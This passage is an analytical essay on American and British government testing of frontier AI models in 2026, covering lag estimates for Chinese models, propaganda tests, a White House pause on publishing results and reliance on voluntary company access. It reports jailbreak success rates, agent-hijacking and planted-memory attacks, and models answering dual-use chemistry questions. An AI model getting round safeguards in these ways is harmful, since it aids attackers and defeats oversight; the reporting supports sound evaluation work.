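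The later reports have plainer titles and no statement from the secretary, and some of their findings are awkward for him. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a report by Republican chairmen who want Chinese models out of sensitive systems, attributed the models' spread in American business partly to cost and "near-frontier performance", which is hard to reconcile with "trailing far behind".

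### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The best-known number in these reports is the lag of about eight months for V4 Pro. CAISI estimated it with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

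p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI took results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted them, assuming that a model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. It gave equal weight to five subjects (hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a subject. It then converted ability to a scale like chess ratings, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a given task by ten.

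V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies its odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Opus 4.6, 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, should succeed about 76% of the time.

CAISI converted points into months by finding the American model with about the same ability as V4 Pro. That model was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

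The statistical error in V4 Pro's score is small, at 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tasks matters much more. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four and trailed by a point on the fifth. Opus 4.6 was only about two months older, so a tester who used those subjects alone could have reported a lag of two months or less. V4 Pro fell behind on the rest:

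| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI has a good defence of its mixture of tests. The three mathematics tests could hardly separate strong models from very strong ones, since even GPT-5.4 mini scored 90% or more on each. But a single ability score can hide that a model matches its rivals in one subject and is far behind in another. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking tasks on V4 Pro and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

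V4 Pro scored roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its own set of benchmarks before seeing the results. That would rule out picking tests because V4 Pro did badly on them, but readers have to take CAISI's word for the timing.

### Secret benchmarks and a British check

CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so critics can object that nobody else can check it. Hartford made that complaint about the 2025 report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling such tests "advocacy research". He had a stake in the argument too, because he develops open models, some of them deliberately "uncensored". Keeping the tasks private does help keep them out of training data, as with UK AISI's private tasks in 2024.

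The Chinese model V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by about as much on CAISI's private test, PortBench, as on an outside body's test, which counts in CAISI's favor. The gap was 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks were also withheld from the public but belong to the ARC Prize Foundation.

UK AISI provides a better check, since it has no duty to promote American technology. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on the institute's own set of 70 hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. On the 70 tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, an American model four months older. CAISI had found the same match in hacking ability using different tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months.

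The British institute estimated that V4 Pro was five months behind on the 70 tasks, but on a simulated network the model did worse than an American one seven months older. Across both kinds of test, the institute put the recent gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. The British estimates cover only hacking, so they don't contradict CAISI's estimate of eight months for all subjects, but they make it look like one reasonable estimate among several, perhaps towards the high end.

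UK AISI also warned that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tuned its setup to them. CAISI may have underestimated the models it tested too, but it tried to be fair. It used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores to check for errors. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and the scores would have been 5–10% lower without it.

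*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is another example. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 achieved the most serious kind of browser exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on 20. Yet K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses without help.

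The figures are not entirely consistent. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the exploit benchmark, but CAISI's own report, published six days earlier, gives 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. Neither report explains the difference, which is too small to change the ranking.

### What CAISI ran, and what customers use

Hartford's main charge was that NIST had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and downloading the model's weights, which can be run without sending data to anyone. He accused NIST of counting downloads as part of a national-security threat while offering no evidence of spyware or a backdoor.

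He was right that the release offered no such evidence, but it did not claim to have found any. CAISI ran the weights itself, so its security results don't depend on Chinese servers. Even when a model runs on your own machine, an attacker who hijacks an agent that can read email and send messages can make it send out passwords.

A better objection, which points in nearly the opposite direction, is that the GLM-5.2 report compared a bare model with finished products. CAISI tested the Chinese models without the filters that a hosting company might add, but in that report it tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, including any separate filters the companies had built. CAISI replied that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves do get a bare model, and it warned that tests of the companies' online services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.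 That is a fair reply for those users, but it leaves open how safe a customer of Z.ai's own service would be.

For the capability tests, CAISI instead switched off the American companies' separate filters so that refusals would not lower the scores. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it means the best American hacking scores belong to versions the public can't use, whereas a criminal can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals.

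Some of CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 were also quite favourable. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it held out against CAISI's automated attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But in ten longer tasks it never refused to help build a working exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The favourable results should carry extra weight with a reader who suspects CAISI of disparaging Chinese AI.

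Its September finding on GLM-5.3 also has outside support. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leaders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests and never worked on the protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so their comparison deserves more caution than Irregular's.

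### Which American models?

A different set of reference models could change several of the headline results. Hartford asked why CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those from the French company Mistral, since open models in general might have weaker safeguards. He also wanted older American models for comparison. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which Hartford overlooked here, although he had called it "hilariously easy to jailbreak" a few paragraphs earlier. But one model is a small sample, and the press release gives only a single average for the American models, which doesn't show how gpt-oss did.

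The "12 times" figure is especially sensitive to this choice. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested a related attack, in which someone plants a false memory for an agent to act on later. Attacks meant to hijack a system succeeded 46% of the time against DeepSeek V4, 43% against Kimi K2.6, 38% against Google's Gemini 3.1 and 5% against Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek therefore looks nine times as vulnerable as Sonnet, but only about a fifth more vulnerable than Gemini. CAISI's 2025 comparison included no Google model. The 2026 results come from different attacks on newer models, so they don't refute CAISI's figure, but they suggest that "American models" is too broad a category for one ratio.

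The cost results are just as sensitive to the choice of comparison model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model close enough in both performance and price, and found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark. UK AISI compared it with Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking ability. On tasks that both models reliably solved, Opus cost about 45 times as much, at $12.50 per task compared with 28 cents for V4 Pro. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model.

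The British figures may be more informative for anyone worried about attackers. CAISI gave every model the same allowance of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, which is a reasonable way to compare skill. But at the prices UK AISI used, one long network attack cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so the same money would buy roughly 70 attempts with the Chinese model. An agency trying to cause alarm might have preferred equal dollar budgets, which would probably have made the Chinese models look more dangerous.

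### Testing for one government's propaganda

CAISI's political test is the easiest part of the programme to call advocacy. CAISI asked models about sensitive subjects and measured how often their answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In the 2025 press release, NIST reported that DeepSeek echoed "four times as many inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American models. Ticong reported that, in one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models. The fourfold difference fits the Chinese answers, but the English rate was only about double that of the American models.

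In CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, and warned readers not to compare these scores with the earlier ones.

Other researchers have mostly found the same tendency. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty with ten prompts per language. All six Chinese models failed, and DeepSeek R1 passed none of the prompts in either language. The study counted the claim that Taiwan belongs to China as propaganda, a standard Beijing would reject. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the European research institute CEIAS, found the tendency even in questions about other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in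 about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

It is less clear that everyone who uses the models will encounter this bias. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek R1's answers to 100 questions about China differed markedly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but that answers from the version hosted by Amazon did not. The audit warned that using Chinese models as the baseline could have produced different results. However, *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's guidance.

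That warning bears on Hartford's complaint that CAISI "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias". CAISI did test American models for agreement with Beijing's positions, but it didn't test either group for agreement with Washington's. Its best defence is that China has rules on the political content AI may produce, so a Chinese model's answers may reflect state control as well as its training data. A government may reasonably want to warn its citizens about that. But a tester can't tell how unusual the Chinese models are without also testing for agreement with at least one other government's positions.

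Officials also had a message in mind before CAISI published any scores, though that doesn't make the results false. In July 2025, about two weeks before the Action Plan, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a government memo about tests that the State and Commerce Departments were already running. A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks.

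### Chinese models in public, American models in private

The strongest evidence of bias is CAISI's choice of what to publish. On NIST's list of the centre's work, every evaluation of a named model since June 2025 is of a Chinese model. The last report devoted to an American model was the joint test of o1 in December 2024. CAISI did not publish reports on most of the 40-odd assessments it had completed by May 2026.

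The reports on Chinese models also include American models for reference, and some of the American results are alarming. On the exploit benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% to GLM-5.2's 21%. Lutnick treated a higher score as a sign of American dominance, but a pessimist could treat the same number as a warning about Mythos. CAISI published no report on whether the score was a cause for concern, and nothing about an American model as critical as the 2024 finding that public jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards.

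CAISI can give two good reasons for the imbalance. The White House had ordered it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and it tests unreleased American ones under voluntary agreements with companies that might withdraw if it exposed their weaknesses. Neither reason applies to gpt-oss. Anyone can download it, so CAISI could run the hijacking, jailbreak and safeguards tests on it and publish the results under its own name, as it did for GLM-5.2, without OpenAI's cooperation.

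## Who decides what the American centre may publish?

By the summer of 2026, officials outside the Commerce Department had begun to decide what CAISI made public, so its staff could not have published a report on gpt-oss just because they thought it worthwhile. No rule prevented those officials from doing so. Congress had not established the centre in law, and the six tasks that NIST still lists on the centre's page do not include publishing results. The reports on Claude, o1 and DeepSeek came out because the people in charge at the time wanted them to.

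### What Trump ordered in June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a new way of testing the most capable models.

The three agencies were to build "a classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They were also to design a voluntary framework under which a company could ask the government whether a model it was developing crossed the threshold and, if it did, give officials access for up to 30 days. Trump ruled out any compulsory licence or clearance.

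Under the order, those 30 days of government access come before the company releases the model "to other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together and which might include operators of critical infrastructure. News stories often described the 30 days as a period before general release, but the order sets no minimum interval between the limited release and the public one.

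CAISI does not appear in the order. NIST appears in the testing section only as the channel through which the three agencies must consult the commerce secretary. The new tests cover only "advanced cyber capabilities", which leaves out biology and chemistry, two of the three dangers named in the centre's remit.

The agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which also leaves out the public. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), this lets him decide when sharing is appropriate, but I think a narrower reading fits the grammar better.

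Under the previous sentence, the agencies must "determine" the threshold, so the determination is probably about which models count as covered. The difference may be small in practice, because the NSA helps run a process whose results are classified from the start and stay secret unless someone decides to release them.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the order did not define a covered frontier model or make clear which organisations would do the technical work. The briefing also notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about tests, so Trump did not take away an existing public right to see results.

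### The fight in May

The order came after a month of fighting inside the administration over who should test models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made the fight more urgent. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the model had found more than 10,000 "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. National-security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, should evaluate such a model before its release.

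Officials proposed several agencies to run the testing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by governments. Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026) recounts that the office's director, Sean Cairncross, also suggested a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Department already had CAISI. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* quoted a person who called the contest between Commerce officials and national-security aides a "knife fight".

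On 5 May CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the afternoon of 11 May the announcement had gone and its link led to an error page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later led to the centre's home page. Gold explains in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from late August, that the White House asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the order Trump was planning to sign.

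Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has complained of "deleted blog posts" at the centre. Reuters, Gold and Uren all describe the deletion of this one announcement, so he probably meant that, despite the plural. The announcement was about agreements and contained no test results. The press had already covered it, so deleting it kept little from the public, but anyone working at CAISI would have learned who had the final say over its website.

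An early draft of the executive order gave the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days with each new model. Trump postponed the order on 21 May, hours before the planned announcement, CyberScoop reported. Silicon Valley's allies in the administration had lobbied against it, arguing that it would repeat Biden's approach. The version Trump signed cut the 90 days to 30. Optimists got a shorter wait and a promise of no licences, and the national-security camp got a classified test, but neither result helped people who wanted to read the findings.

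### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

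Gold's sources describe harsher restrictions. They say the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and barred it from meetings between agencies. This seems slightly at odds with the Journal's report that CAISI would continue to work with the rest of the government. Perhaps its staff could still help other agencies with tests but could not attend meetings where officials discussed policy.

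The stated concern is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack or a weapons test, but a weaker reason to withhold a score. The pause also seems to have been broader than the order behind it. Trump had asked for classified tests of hacking, while the Journal described a pause on CAISI's public reviews in general.

### A ban without a report

Later in June the government moved to restrict access to some models, a much stronger action than publishing a bad review. The Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Gold reports that the order forced Anthropic to withdraw the models. Around the same time, the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its strongest model to government-approved partners.

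Officials worried that users could write prompts that got around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for the Wall Street Journal, said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that few specifics were known. Anthropic argued that the government's action was overblown and had no technical basis. The two sides eventually settled their dispute, and Anthropic released the models widely.

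In 2024, US AISI found a similar weakness in Claude and published how often the jailbreaks worked, how it graded the answers and how well the grader agreed with people. Readers could use this to judge whether the problem was serious. In 2026 the consequences were far greater, but readers had almost no evidence to judge by. A pessimist might suppose that the government had found something frightening, while an optimist might suppose that officials had panicked or were punishing a company they disliked, and neither had test results that could change the other's mind.

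### Two reports in forty, or five

In an announcement that later disappeared, NIST said CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations" by 5 May 2026. The preceding sentence in the announcement is about evaluations that CAISI's agreements with developers make possible. CAISI downloaded and tested the Chinese models without an agreement, so on a strict reading of "such" they are not among the 40. On that reading, the only public reports are the two joint ones on Claude and o1 from late 2024, less than 5% of the total.

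On a more generous reading, the 40 include every model the centre had tested. Three reports on Chinese models had come out by then, which brings the public total to five, or less than one in eight. These figures are rough because NIST did not define an evaluation. One model might account for several evaluations, and CAISI's first DeepSeek report covered three models.

Most of the centre's findings were already private a month before anyone told it to stop publishing. Its last report on an American model had appeared in December 2024, so the pause did not interrupt a series of such reports.

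The pause barely interrupted the reports on Chinese models either. CAISI had taken seven months to publish its first three, and it published the next three between mid-July and September. In November the Associated Press wrote, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which was too sweeping a description of the summer.

Officials must have made an exception for Chinese models or lifted the pause for them. That makes it harder to defend the pause as a way to keep dangerous information from attackers. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it unobserved, and the joint report made public the finding that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses without help. A similar finding about a closed American model would be less useful to criminals, because the developer could watch for misuse and close their accounts.

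A decent reply is that a closed model's developer can fix a weakness before others hear of it, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the government can at best warn the likely victims. But this justifies a delay of only weeks. In 2024 US AISI told Anthropic first and still published its report on Claude four weeks after the model's release.

### An empty chair and questions from Congress

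Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July, after about three months in the job. He had replaced Collin Burns, whom the administration dropped within days. By Straight Arrow's count, Fall was the third testing chief to leave in about a year. Straight Arrow did not link his departure to the pause. But in the 5 May announcement, Fall had called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, and the White House had his statement taken down within a week.

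The Commerce Department suggested it could name a permanent director within weeks. By 8 November it still had not, and the head of NIST was filling in. An acting director who also has to run NIST is poorly placed to argue with the White House about a report.

Gold reported that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask about the vacancy. The Associated Press also dates Congress's questions about the missing test reports to August, but Senator Budd had already raised them in a letter of 26 June. He addressed it to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only copied in Lutnick, so he had identified the decision-makers fairly well.

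The deadline for the new testing framework was 1 August, but in late August people at AI companies told Gold they were still unsure which types of models the government would review. Some officials wanted to send the tests through the NSA. Others objected that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

### From Commerce to the White House

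The centre became CAISSI after Trump ordered agencies to adopt the term "Super Intelligence" at the end of September. NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), gives a clue to the timing, because the agency opened it in 2017 and last modified it on 30 September 2026. Unlike two other decisions that autumn, the renaming did not change who could publish what.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to bring federal work on AI together, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That month he also named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI "czar". In May, Cairncross had wanted to put a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. By October the director was coordinating AI policy for the whole government, but the testing centre remained in the Commerce Department.

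On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration made decisions about AI.

In the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April. If so, Cairncross was already one of its managers, at Lutnick's invitation, when he helped to silence it in June. This doesn't fit easily with a bitter fight between the two camps. The official may have been describing a defeat as an invitation, or Lutnick may have offered to share control in the hope of keeping the centre.

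The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. If the Commerce Department had formally transferred the centre, there would be a signed document that Congress could request. Under an informal arrangement, a White House official can ask for a change to a report and the Commerce Department can still truthfully describe the centre as its own.

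Kratsios and Cairncross also have known views about the centre's work. Kratsios complained in 2025 that the government was running tests for existential risk, and wanted NIST to leave evaluations largely to companies. A pessimist would not expect him to push to publish an alarming result.

### The documents on the testing framework

Outsiders have had little success in finding out how the new tests work or in reading the results. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the voluntary testing framework, and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office later wrote that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

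This refusal is harder to defend than keeping a test secret. A list of hacking tasks could help an attacker, or let a developer train a model to pass the test. The rules on which companies take part, what they must hand over and who sees the findings would help either of them much less, and a sceptic would need those rules to judge whether the process is independent.

### The Accord and its auditors

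In September 2026 the leading AI companies also agreed to a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In early November the administration had not yet said how it would monitor them. On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

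CAISI appears to have no role in this. Yet testing models and helping industry write voluntary standards are two of its main tasks, and it already has agreements with several of the companies. An auditor might well do good work, and may have more staff than the centre. But a company that hires its own auditor has some influence over how thorough the audit is. The British government founded its institute in 2023 partly because it did not want companies to mark their own homework, and auditors hired by the companies only partly address that concern.

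### Results that reached the public by other routes

Some of the centre's work still reached the public through a partner. On 28 October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It was the first product of the company's partnership with the centre, which began in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions that experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked. The government chose chemistry as the subject.

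The questions are about ordinary chemistry that someone could also use to do harm, such as how to synthesise a particular substance. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. A typical model answered about half of them correctly, and the best about 67%. The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and then answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

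This finding concerns the safeguards of frontier models on a subject close to chemical weapons, and it came out while the centre was publishing nothing of the kind under its own name. Scale keeps the questions private, which shows that such results can be published without them. However, Scale has an interest in showing that such tests are needed, so it is not a neutral substitute for the centre. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests "over and over again" for the government.

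Other parts of NIST remained free to announce new tests. In late July the agency launched a programme that gives researchers a closed environment for comparing models on data the models have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). A division other than CAISI runs the programme. The White House evidently objected to CAISI's reviews of frontier models, not to everything NIST might measure.

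### What secrecy protects

Some of the centre's work has to stay secret. Developers often give it models with some or all safeguards removed, and its agreements allow tests in classified settings. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only a government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. If the centre published such a finding in detail, spies would learn which model to question and what to ask.

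The NSA also knows more about hacking than almost anyone. Uren accepts that intelligence agencies should help test models but thinks they should not control the whole process, because they lack expertise in biology and chemistry. Moving tests to the security agencies does not guarantee better tests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, points out that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

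In Britain that same summer, UK AISI's hacking reports named American models as well as Chinese ones and gave their scores and costs. The reports showed that the models were dangerous without explaining how to carry out an attack.

UK AISI has been more guarded about biology, and did not publish its biology results on Claude and o1. British practice therefore supports some of the American secrecy, especially about weapons, but gives little support to a general pause on reports about hacking. CAISI put its name to one of UK AISI's hacking reports six weeks after the pause became public.

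### What the centre might gain

The case for bringing the centre closer to the White House is that it had little money or influence to lose. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Gold puts its funding at less than $15 million and its staff at roughly 30. A body that small, shut out of the meetings where officials made policy, could write excellent reports that no one in power read. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

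British experience suggests that an institute can keep publishing after such a move. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July, which brought it closer to the prime minister, and no instruction to stop publishing has been reported. But Britain moved an institute with more than 100 technical staff. The American plan was to take three officials out of a centre with about 30 people and no permanent director, and put them under a man who had already told the centre to be quiet. By 8 November neither the money nor a new director had arrived.

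### What silence can tell a reader

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered any of the centre's findings, as some critics fear the White House might. But outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone did. Readers could spot the doubtful o1 score in 2024 only because the institutes had published their results in detail.

Withholding reports does damage even if every finding is honest, because readers can then learn nothing from silence. The invented reader from earlier thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous and trusts the tester to flag 90 of 100 dangerous models and 10 of 100 harmless ones. If the tester publishes every warning, it will be silent about 10 of 100 dangerous models and 90 of 100 harmless ones, so silence about a model it has tested lowers her estimate from 50% to 10%.

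If officials let the tester publish only one warning in ten, it would be silent about 91 of the dangerous models and 99 of the harmless ones, and silence would lower her estimate only to 48%. She would learn almost nothing from the testers' work, although they had done it equally well. If officials allowed no warnings about American models at all, silence about one of them would leave her estimate at 50%.

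## How much do the institutes depend on the companies they test?

White House officials can stop the American centre from publishing a result, but a developer can prevent the test, because neither institute has a legal right to examine an unreleased model. Pessimists and present-harms critics both suspect that this dependence has made the testers too friendly to the industry. Pessimists mainly fear that testers will play down a danger so that the company invites them back, while present-harms critics are more likely to object that voluntary tests make companies look supervised when nobody can make them do anything. Both groups could share the complaint that Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, made after Anthropic withheld a model from UK AISI in September 2026. He wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", according to The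 Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### The American agreements

US AISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a formal collaboration on research, testing and evaluation. The agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after release, but they were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped cooperating without a penalty.

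By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships continued under "updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). The government did not say in its announcement what the companies gained or gave up.

NIST was more specific about access, saying that developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. That word allows for exceptions, but NIST did not name any.

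The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, whose results are harder to publish. NIST wrote that the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and the government's understanding of AI capabilities and foreign competition. It did not mention informing the public. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the agreements and stressed that they are voluntary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

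These five companies did not include Meta or Nvidia, which both develop open models. The White House's own review process, which officials discussed with technology leaders in August, would also cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Anyone can test an open model after its release, as CAISI did with the Chinese ones, but by then nobody can recall it. Testing before release is therefore arguably more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

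### What British testers got to see

The British institute's access to companies' models grew out of the testing agreement made at Bletchley, which companies have honoured unevenly. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment tests. The best-documented cases since then follow.

| Model | Released | British access |
|---|---|---|
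| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Before release, perhaps with safeguards still on |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Only after release |
| GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Summer 2025 | Deep access, including versions that did not refuse |
| Gemini 3 | Late 2025 | Before release |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes, as the only government body outside the United States |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September 2026 | Before release |
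| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | None before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly none before release |

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that UK AISI had probably had only the shallowest access to the model, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. This inference from Anthropic's silence could be wrong. But better access was possible, since Google DeepMind had by then let some outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

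A company can also limit a test by handing over the model late. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing. The lightest is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and a write-up. If the results are worrying, staff spend one to two weeks examining the model more closely by hand. A full examination by outside experts, sometimes with human volunteers, can take several weeks more. A developer who delivers a model ten days before launch therefore leaves time for only the lightest test, even if the agreement allows more.

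A good relationship with a company can make the tests much better. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the institutes' work with OpenAI in 2025, UK AISI could use versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and it could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. It found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. It would probably have found fewer without this access, so closeness to a company is not always a sign of capture.

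Google was less forthcoming with Gemini 2.5 Pro. After failing to answer an earlier question about government testing, it told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it on 25 March 2025. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google later gave the institute Gemini 3 before release. The public embarrassment may have contributed to this change, though Google might have made it anyway.

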